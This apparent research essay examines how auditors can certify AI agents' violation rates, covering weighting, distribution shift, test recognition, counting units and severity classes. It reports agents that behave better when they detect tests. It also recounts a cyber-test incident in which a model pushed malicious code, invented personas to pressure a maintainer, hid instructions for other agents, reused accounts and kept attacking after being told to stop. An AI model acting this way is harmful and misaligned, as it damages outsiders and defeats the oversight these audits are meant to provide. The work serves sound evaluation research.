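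Suppose construction contracts make up 1% of the audited tasks and 10% of deployment. Each construction task then gets a weight of 10, and every other task gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. In an audit of 3,000 tasks, one violation in a construction task therefore raises the estimated violation rate in deployment by 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.03 without weighting.

A clean audit has no violations to weight, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights, but the upper bound still depends on them. Only about 30 of the 3,000 tasks involved construction, and 30 clean tasks are compatible with a violation rate of nearly 10% on construction contracts. These contracts make up a tenth of deployment, so the overall rate could be about 1%, ten times the threshold. An auditor who can choose the tasks would do better to include 300 construction contracts from the start, which brings the bound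 back to about 0.1%.

The usual formula for the effective sample size of weighted data divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives about 1,650 cases, which would suggest a bound of 0.18%. This bound is far too low because the formula describes how much an average typically varies, while rare violations might all fall in the group with the largest weight.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that ordinary binomial bounds such as Clopper–Pearson do not apply to weighted results, because each result can take values other than 0 and 1. The replacement bound in that paper depends on the largest weight. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the allowance for sampling error is proportional to the largest weight.

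*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies importance weighting to AI agents to bound the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure that testing has not revealed. After a clean audit every failure would be new, so this chance equals the violation rate. The test works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with one dollar, wins a little after each clean case and loses after a failure. If the true rate is at or above the threshold, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it is evidence that the rate is lower.

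Weighting requires smaller bets, because a failure with weight B must not lose the gambler more money than they have. The largest allowed stake is therefore 1/B of the unweighted maximum. With the largest allowed stakes, the simplest version of the test needs 2,998 clean cases for a threshold of 0.1% without weighting, and 29,959 when B is 10.

Li and colleagues note that testers can guarantee a limit on B by drawing at least 1/B of their cases from the deployment distribution. With B = 10, an auditor could draw 300 of 3,000 cases that way and choose the rest freely. But the worst-case bound would be 1%, no better than the 300 cases would give on their own. The other 2,700 help only if they cover the situations that lead to violations.

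Weighting can also reduce the number of test cases needed when the auditor has a good idea of where violations occur. Suppose kickback offers are 1% of deployment tasks, and the auditor makes them half of a 3,000-task audit that finds no violations. The audit then bounds violations that occur only in response to such offers at 0.002% of deployment tasks, but the bound for violations elsewhere roughly doubles, to 0.2%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a similar weakness when researchers sample from a model altered to fail more often. Reweighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces, and a few heavily weighted failures can make the estimate very unstable.

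All of this assumes that the weights are right. If construction makes up 20% of deployment instead of 10%, the bound doubles to 2%. When auditors estimate the weights from data, their estimation errors add to the uncertainty, and they cannot tell how common a situation will become from a sample that contains no examples of it.

### How deployment can differ

Importance weighting suits cases where the mix of requests changes, for example toward more construction and fewer office supplies, but the agent's chance of breaking the law in each situation stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*.

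New tools and permissions are harder to handle. If the company lets the agent sign contracts after an audit in which it could only draft them, signing a contract has zero probability in the audited distribution, and computing the weight would require dividing by zero. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models by having them continue real conversations from earlier deployments. They warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

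Hostile users look for situations where an agent fails and then repeat them, so the deployment distribution depends on the agent's weaknesses. An agent might break the law in only one audited situation in 10,000. If attackers who send 1% of its tasks find that situation and use it every time, the violation rate rises to about 1%.

The mix of situations also changes over time, and so can the agent's behaviour. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates within each deployment of a model. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. They suggest that the most recent conversations may be the best guide to the next deployment. Assurance requires some limit on change. Li and colleagues write that if the failure rate could change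 arbitrarily from one case to the next, deciding when it was low enough would be "hopeless", because past cases would carry no information about future ones.

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored the similarity of texts by their shared words and, separately, by a neural network's representation of their meaning. On these two measures, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 and 0.19 with each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 with the real queries. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so similar results on both would not show that either represents deployment.

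Kaur stresses that these figures describe only ordinary use. A suite of harmful requests could be far from everyday queries but close to what attackers send, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether it is, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. An auditor also cannot convert a similarity score into a value of B or an unsampled share, because requests with very different wording can produce the same behaviour, and a small change, such as an added offer of a kickback, can produce a violation.

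### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Even if the auditor matches the mix of tasks in deployment perfectly, cues that reveal a test may appear in nearly every audited case and almost never in deployment.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy such cues are to spot. They collected records of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 working in traditional tests and in real conversations, then asked separate copies of the model to classify each record. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests seemed to come from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

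Suppose the purchasing agent obeys the law whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 98.9% of them. Only about 33 of its 3,000 clean tasks would then be evidence of how it behaves when it believes the task is real, and 33 clean tasks give an upper bound of 8.7%. If it recognises every test, the audit gives no bound.

More tests of the same kind may not help. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits what auditors can learn from any number of tests.

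The copies saw the whole record afterwards and were asked a direct question, so the detector's success does not prove that GPT-5.2 recognised the tests while it was doing them. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, 1.2% and 26.8% of records contained explicit reasoning that the model was in such a test, compared with 0.018% in production. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded, which they call *metagaming*, in 62–76% of these test records and 0.12% of production conversations.

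A model can also represent the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with moderate accuracy or better, in all six models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one.

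Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, which are optional annotations in computer code, more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled their main model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and the remaining gap in a smaller model was 65 points. An auditor who discards the records in which an agent mentions a test therefore still cannot rule out that being tested affected the agent's behaviour.

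### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models that received it.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude models suggests that the effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Both versions of the task were tests, so neither rate measures what the model does in real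 use.

Developers can intervene more directly by suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which suppressing some of these signals in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned behaviour more common. Anthropic later reported, in a passage that Ivanov quotes, that suppressing one such signal in another Claude model moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random signals had much less effect, so damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the increase.

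The effect does not always go in that direction. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) raised and lowered test awareness inside several models and found that the effect on safety differed between them.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All of the six models they tested made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning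 that it would respect in ordinary work.

An auditor therefore cannot assume that a test understates or overstates an agent's violation rate. For certification, understating the rate is the danger. If recognising the test reduced violations as much as peralice's added line reduced cheating, an audited rate of 0.1% could correspond to nearly 0.5% in deployment.

Developers do not yet report enough information to make such a correction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated review judged test awareness to have shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit records, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

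Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model for the same reason.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Every deployment differs somewhat from its audit, and a figure such as "below 0.1% with 95% confidence" may persuade people who never learn the assumptions behind it. One could therefore conclude that statistical guarantees are void for AI agents. Kaur agrees that a clean benchmark result is not evidence about deployment without an assumption linking the two, but rejects the conclusion that benchmarks are close to worthless. Williams and colleagues likewise present their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled.

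A conditional guarantee is more useful when someone can check or enforce its condition. The mix of requests is fairly easy to check because a company can see what kinds of task its agent receives without judging whether each action was lawful. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen deployment tasks is of an unaudited kind, such tasks make up less than 0.1% of all deployment tasks, with 95% confidence. If the remaining tasks follow the audited mix, adding this to the audit's 0.1% bound gives a bound of about 0.2% on the rate of unlawful actions, with at least 90% joint confidence.

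A company can also enforce the condition by withholding new tools until another audit, or by sending unfamiliar tasks to a person. If 1% of tasks are of unaudited kinds and the agent reliably hands them all over, the original bound of 0.1% applies to the rest. If the company instead requires the agent to handle 99.5% of all tasks, the calculation in *Certify or Refuse* shows that the agent has to accept half of the unfamiliar ones, and that in the worst case these alone would give it a violation rate of about 0.5%.

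The sceptics have a stronger case on hostile users and test recognition. A company cannot make attackers follow the audited mix of situations, and running more tests that the agent recognises cannot establish that it behaves the same way in real use. Making the tests resemble deployment is more promising. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, the rates on all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. This makes it less likely that recognition has a large effect, but it does not bound the violation rate, because the agent could still respond to cues that those measures missed.

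## Choosing what to count: actions, tasks, episodes or users

So far, the violation rate has been a share of tasks. An auditor could also report it as a share of the agent's actions, its *episodes* (complete runs of one task) or its users. The purchasing agent did each of its 3,000 tasks once, so it had one episode per task. In other audits an agent runs the same task many times, so episodes outnumber tasks.

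Kaur argues that a harm rate always depends on both the model and how the testers provoke, score and sample its behaviour. The choice of unit is one of these testing decisions, and it can change the reported rate by a factor of thousands.

### One set of tests, many rates

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated computer networks. The agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's open-source software and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting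 harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine Mythos 5 runs were affected. These counts give the following rates, with 95% intervals that treat the runs or actions as independent.

| What is counted | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
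|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |
| Runs, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0–36.0% |
| Runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1–14.9% |
| Runs, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| Models | 2 of 7 | 29% | 4–71% |
| Actions, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 16 per 100 runs | 9–24 |
| Actions, Mythos 5 | 17 in 43 runs | 40 per 100 runs | 23–63 |
| Actions, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 in 35 runs | 6 per 100 runs | 1–21 |

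The interval for models means little, because AISI did not draw the seven models at random from a larger population. None of the rows gives a share of actions, because AISI's summary does not include the total number of actions. If the average run had 1,000 actions, the 19 would be about 0.016% of all actions, roughly 1/500 of the share of runs affected.

AISI counted actions outside the scope of the test, which are not necessarily unlawful. A person who knowingly planted malware in someone's software would be committing a crime, but opening an account under a false name might only break a website's terms. A lawyer reviewing the same 122 records for unlawful actions could therefore count more or fewer than 19.

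### Why the 19 actions are not independent

AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. A timeline from its technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers 34.5 hours. The agent mistook an unrelated software project for part of its task, and that one mistake led to a series of actions. The agent submitted malicious code to the project, then hid instructions for other AI agents in a bug report and emailed the maintainers under invented names. When an outsider warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to vouch for it.

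Mythos 5's 17 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. If the actions had been independent, they would have affected about 14 runs, so the interval of 23 to 63 actions per 100 runs, which assumes independence, is too narrow. AISI's summary does not include the number of actions in each run, but each affected run had at least one, so no run had more than nine. Depending on how the actions were divided, the margin of error should be about 1.2 to 2.2 times as wide as it would be under independence.

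The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. All 122 runs also used the same two networks, so the design effect makes them much less informative about new networks than 122 different assignments would be.

Some runs also contained a configuration error that put the intended route to the solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried that route in seven of the ten runs where its instructions forbade it. This 70% rate counts different conduct from the 21% in the table, and these ten runs are not the ten in which AISI found unsanctioned actions.

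Even the number of actions depends on how a reviewer defines an action. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of Mythos 5's other affected runs, the model repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer. A reviewer could count one action per run or one per guess.

### Which step counts as the violation

AISI researchers later built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent might attack an outsider's software to solve a cybersecurity challenge. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into five stages, from investigating the outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never reached it.

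GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks but never tried to deliver malicious code, so an auditor would record zero events for it unless they counted preparation as well as attempted delivery. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of delivery, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. A count of attempted deliveries alone can therefore be low because of obstacles that the agent might not meet elsewhere.

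The simulation tool, Petri, can roll a conversation back and continue it differently, so one test may have several branches. This adds another choice of unit. If an agent breaks the law only in the first of four branches, the test counts as a violation under an "any branch" rule, as clean under a "last branch" rule, and as a quarter of a violation under an average.

### Converting between units

Suppose each action is unlawful with probability q, independently of the others. An episode of m actions then contains at least one violation with probability

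1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If q is one in 10,000, an episode of 200 actions has a 1.98% chance of containing at least one violation. For a user who assigns the agent 50 such episodes, or 10,000 actions, the chance is 63%. The same agent therefore has a violation rate of 0.01% per action, about 2% per episode or 63% per user.

How strict a 0.1% threshold is also depends heavily on the unit. A 0.1% limit on actions would allow violations in 18% of 200-action episodes, while the same limit on users with 10,000 actions each would require a violation rate of about one in ten million actions.

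When violations cluster, as they often do, the formula overstates how many episodes and users they affect. In the next table, the action rate stays at one in 10,000 and only the clustering varies.

| Pattern of violations | Episodes affected | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.98% | 63% |
| Bursts of 20 in one episode, spread across all users | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Bursts of 20 in one episode, all among 1% of users | 0.1% | 1.0% |
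| Every action for one user in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Some evidence suggests that agents' violations come in bursts. Järviniemi and colleagues had Mythos 5 continue, in a simulation, from a summary of its progress just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. In separate tests, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview never began sabotaging safety research on its own, but continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

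When violations cluster, a clean audit of actions is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to certify an action rate below 0.1% and collects the required 2,995 clean actions. These fit into 15 episodes of 200 actions each. If an agent exactly at the threshold commits its violations in bursts of 20, only 1% of its episodes contain any, and it has an 86% chance of completing 15 episodes lawfully. An auditor who treated the actions as independent would put that chance at 5%.

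Two conversions between action rates and episode rates hold however violations cluster within episodes. If the share of actions that are unlawful is below q, the share of m-action episodes with a violation is below m × q, because each affected episode contains at least one unlawful action. If episodes are equally long and the share with a violation is below some rate, the share of actions that are unlawful is also below that rate. This second conversion can fail when lengths vary, because an agent that breaks the law only in its longest episodes can have a higher violation rate per action than per episode.

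The auditor of the purchasing agent can therefore draw whole episodes at random, so that clustering within episodes does not invalidate the calculation. If one customer's episodes also resemble each other, the auditor should draw customers at random instead. This takes more work, because certifying that fewer than 0.1% of customers experience a violation requires checking every episode of 2,995 customers and finding no violations.

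### Violations that take several steps

Some violations require a series of successful steps. To rig a bid, for example, the purchasing agent might have to identify a rival bidder, make contact, agree a price and submit a matching offer. An auditor can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared situation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a clean result at every step shows about an agent that can keep trying.

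Their main example has four steps, called milestones, with ten failed attempts at each. The attempts come from 2024 tests of early Gemini models, but the calculation applies to any agent. If the agent succeeds at each milestone with probability p, the chance that all 40 attempts fail is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so at 97.5% confidence the success rate could still be as high as 8.8% at every milestone.

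What this means for the whole task depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of that on any one try is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. In B attempts, such a run of successes can end in B − 3 places, so the total risk is at most (B − 3)/16,600. It stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer calculation extends this to 185.
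- If the agent keeps its progress, it only needs four successes in total. Ten attempts then give it a 0.8% chance of completing the task, and eleven give it 1.2%. The same 40 tests therefore certify a risk of at most 1% for only ten attempts.

With 169 attempts and saved progress, an agent with these success rates would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

The gap grows for stricter claims. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an auditor would need about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. Many real agents keep at least some of their progress. They save files, and in AISI's tests some agents used accounts that earlier agents had created.

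An "attempt" here is one try at one milestone. A complete trial runs from the start until the first failure or the end, and can include up to four attempts. In this example the two units give similar limits, 166 trials and 169 attempts, because an agent with such low success rates nearly always fails at the first milestone. If the first three milestones were easy and the last was hard, every trial would use four attempts, and a limit of 166 trials would allow 664 attempts.

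All these limits also assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than in the audit, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the audit does not test this assumption. Suppose the agent passes every milestone when a hidden condition holds, such as a particular phrase appearing in its instructions, and passes none otherwise. If the condition holds in 8.8% of campaigns, separate tests would show an 8.8% success rate at each milestone. But the agent would complete the whole task in 8.8% of campaigns, even if each campaign allowed only four attempts.

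### Published rates with one unit or two

A rate is hard to interpret when its unit is unclear. In 2023, Anthropic reported four bad results among 328 Claude 2 prompts, or 1.2%, with five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. If a prompt counted only when most of its responses were harmful, then between 12 and 668 were harmful, or 0.73% to 41%. The upper end is so high because each of the other 324 prompts could have had two harmful responses without being counted.

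*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives rates per user and per message, although they concern users' condition and not violations by the model. It estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. Combined with the average number of messages per user, these rates show how concentrated the messages are. If users sent an average of 28 messages a week, for example, independent messages of this kind would come from about 0.28% of users. Since they came from only 0.07%, each of those users would have sent about four on average.

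### Whom each unit serves, and how to game it

A rate per action helps engineers design a monitor, because a monitor usually has to approve or block one action at a time. But this rate favours agents that take many small, routine steps. A developer could lower the purchasing agent's rate by having it read every invoice three times, which adds lawful actions without preventing any violations. The rate also depends on how an action is defined, since a single command can run a script that sends 500 fraudulent emails.

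Companies that pay for work by the task, or want to compare an agent with an employee, will usually prefer a rate per task. A developer can lower that rate by splitting the work into more tasks. If one purchase becomes four tasks (finding suppliers, comparing prices, filling in forms and paying) and violations occur only in filling in forms, the rate falls by three quarters. Splitting can also hide a violation. An agent might obtain a rival's planned bid in one task and use it to set a price in another, and a reviewer who sees each record alone may find nothing unlawful in either.

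One reason to count episodes is that a series of linked violations often has a single cause. But an episode with nine violations then counts the same as an episode with one, and the rate depends on how long episodes last. XenoSpectrum reports that the main Mythos 5 run ended only when the model reached its text limit. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 often reached the length limit in their simulations, and that its attack rates might have been higher in longer ones. A developer could therefore lower the rate per episode by stopping the agent sooner.

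A rate per user measures how likely the agent is to break the law on a customer's behalf over a given period. It means little unless the period is stated, because almost any agent will look good over a single day. Developers can lower the rate by including dormant accounts or by counting each employee of a client company as a separate user. The rate also leaves out victims, who are often not users. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted, for example, had not asked an agent to do anything. Victims and regulators may care more about the total number of violations, which can rise while the rate falls if more people use the agent.

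Searches of past records offer a similar choice of denominator. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing nearly four million messages, so a single violation would be one in about 40,000 transcripts or one in nearly four million messages. Widening a search can change the rate much more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents and a search of 481 million transcripts, most from outside the cybersecurity tests where the incidents occurred.

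Fixing the unit before testing stops the auditor from later choosing one that gives a pass, but a developer who knows the unit can still restructure the agent's work to lower the measured rate. Setting thresholds in two units makes this harder. For example, adding lawful actions lowers the rate per action but does not lower the rate per episode. Shortening episodes lowers the rate per episode, but it may not lower the rate per action. The auditor can also publish the number of violations in each affected episode and the total numbers of actions, episodes and users, so that readers can calculate the rate they need and see how much the violations cluster.

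## Weighting grave violations against minor ones

All the rates so far count a late customs form and a bribe as one violation each, whichever unit the auditor chooses. To account for severity, an auditor can give each violation a weight, add up the weights and divide by the number of cases, which gives the *expected harm* per case. The auditor can instead sort violations into *severity classes*, groups treated as equally grave, and set a threshold for each class. A stricter option is an absolute bar, under which an agent fails if it commits even one violation in the gravest class.

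### Three classes with separate thresholds

Suppose the auditor of the purchasing agent treats late or incomplete forms as minor violations, false customs values as serious ones, and bribery and bid-rigging as grave ones. The thresholds are 1%, 0.1% and 0.001% of tasks, respectively. The zero-violation formula gives the number of clean cases needed for each class.

| Class | Threshold | Clean cases, 5% error in each class | Clean cases, 5% joint error |
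|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1% | 299 | 408 |
| Serious | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,093 |
| Grave | 0.001% | 299,572 | 409,433 |

The last column is for an auditor who issues a separate certificate for each class. If each certificate had a 5% chance of being false, an agent that was bad in all three classes could have up to a 15% chance of obtaining at least one false certificate. Dividing the 5% equally among the classes keeps that chance at or below 5%. An auditor who issues a single certificate, and only to agents that pass in every class, can use the smaller numbers, because an agent above the threshold in any class has at most a 5% chance of passing that class's test.

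The auditor can use the same cases for all three classes, checking 409,433 tasks for grave violations, a random 4,093 of them for serious violations too, and 408 of those 4,093 for minor ones as well. Since the grave class determines the total, it makes sense to give it most of the permitted error. Allowing 4% for grave violations and 0.5% for each of the other classes reduces the total to 321,886 tasks, although the serious and minor classes then require 5,296 and 528.

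An agent whose violation rate in each class is a tenth of the threshold is a good one, but it has only about a 29% chance of showing no violations in any of the three classes, as the joint standard requires. As with a single threshold, a longer test that allows a few violations would improve its chances.

### The weighted average after a clean audit

Expected harm is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where each p is the violation rate in one class and each w is the weight of a violation in that class. Suppose the weights are 1, 10 and 1,000, so that one bribe counts as much as 1,000 late forms.

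A clean audit of 3,000 tasks bounds the total violation rate at 0.1% but does not show which class any remaining violations belong to. In the worst case, they are all grave. The bound on expected harm is then 0.1% × 1,000 = 1, equivalent to one minor violation per task. Lowering the bound to one minor violation per 100 tasks would take 299,572 clean tasks, exactly as many as testing the grave class on its own.

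An auditor could get a much lower bound by assuming what share of violations are grave. If one violation in 1,000 is grave and the rest are minor, the average weight is about 2 and the bound falls to one minor violation per 500 tasks. But a clean audit contains no violations from which to estimate that share, so the 500-fold improvement comes entirely from the assumption.

### Defect classes in acceptance sampling

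In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a random sample from a batch of goods and uses the results to accept or reject the whole batch. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) distinguishes three classes of defect. Critical defects are likely to make a product dangerous, or to stop a major item such as a ship or missile from doing its job. Major defects are likely to cause failure or make the product much less usable, and minor defects have little effect on use. Buyers can set a different limit for each class.

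The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Condition of Food Containers* show how such limits work together. For inspections before shipment, they allow 0.25 critical defects, 1.5 major defects, and 6.5 total defects per 100 containers. A batch has to meet all three limits, so having few minor defects cannot make up for too many critical ones. If one defect causes another, the inspector counts only the more serious. For example, a can that has rusted because it leaks has one critical defect. An auditor could likewise count a bribe and the false invoice that hides it as one grave violation.

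These limits are *acceptable quality levels*, which differ from the thresholds used for agents. A batch exactly at the limit passes about 95% of the time, whereas an agent exactly at its threshold should pass at most 5% of the time. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the buyer's protection comes from a second, higher defect level, at which batches should rarely pass. If an auditor mistakenly treated 0.1% as an acceptable quality level, a clean audit would need only 51 cases, and an agent with a violation rate of 5.7% would pass it 5% of the time.

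### Aviation's severity tiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives a maximum acceptable probability for each class of failure.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
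| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure as a target of one accident per 10 million hours, divided among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident. The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole class. Engineers need to divide the target because they analyse each failure separately. An auditor who can look for every grave offence in the same test cases can set one limit for the class.

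Engineers calculate a rate of one in a billion rather than demonstrate it by flying the aircraft, and the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient because its inputs are uncertain. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. Under this rule, the purchasing agent's bribe could go out only if two things failed, such as the agent and a separate check on payments. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, so an agent and a monitor built on the same language model would probably not satisfy the rule.

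### Severity in recent agent benchmarks

Many tests of AI agents ignore how much damage a violation causes. The main measure in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) is the share of executed actions that violate a constraint. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if any executed action violates a constraint.

Other benchmarks use weights, but the weights are close together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) assigns weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to low-, medium- and high-severity violations, and multiplies the violation rate by the average severity of the tasks with violations. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%.

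Limits on how far a score can fall can also make a grave violation count no more than several minor ones. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) scores an agent separately on tool use, resource access and information handling. Each low-severity violation deducts 0.15 points, down to a minimum score of zero, so seven of them lower the score as much as any violation could. The score for the task is the average of the three, so a disastrous leak of information can leave two thirds of it intact. In *GroundEval* (2026), the penalty depends on the share of tool calls that break a rule. One violation in 200 calls lowers the agent's score by about 1%, however serious the violation is.

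Averaging severity scores can also change which agent looks worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used AI judges to score runs from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation. Llama-4-Maverick reached that level in 16.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, yet Llama's average severity was 1.68 and GPT-5.5's was 0.71. Even if all of Llama's intentional violations had scored 5, its other runs would still have averaged at least 1, while GPT-5.5's other runs averaged at most 0.1. Llama's higher average therefore comes largely from runs that the judges scored as negligent or at another level below an intentional violation. Whether that makes Llama the more dangerous agent depends on whether several careless runs are as bad as one deliberate falsification, and averaging scores on a 0-to-5 scale assumes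 an answer to that question.

Another option is to grade each run by its worst action. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, uses seven levels, based on whether an action was reversible, whether it affected other people and whether it gave someone new access. The top level is for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. With GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the top two levels rose from one in 50 to three in 50. That increase is small and could easily be due to chance, but the success rate alone would not have revealed it.

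The gravest violations may also be the hardest to grade. Owiredu-Ashley's three AI judges usually agreed with a rating calculated from the agent's recorded actions, but they placed every top-level chain two levels too low. The three-class audit needs 409,433 tasks to test its grave class. An agent at half the minor threshold would commit about 2,000 minor violations in that many tasks, and the grader would have to recognise any grave violations among them. If the grader put half of all grave violations in a lower class, the audit would need about 819,000 tasks.

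### Weights from the law

The weights in these benchmarks are their designers' choices. For unlawful actions, an auditor might prefer weights that legislatures or courts have already set, but these differ widely depending on the legal source.

Maximum penalties are the easiest weights to look up. Under US federal law, the maximum prison term is two years for bringing in goods with a false customs statement, ten for bid-rigging and twenty for wire fraud. These weights would make wire fraud only ten times as grave as the false statement. They also don't reflect scale, since a $500 fraud and a $500 million fraud can carry the same maximum.

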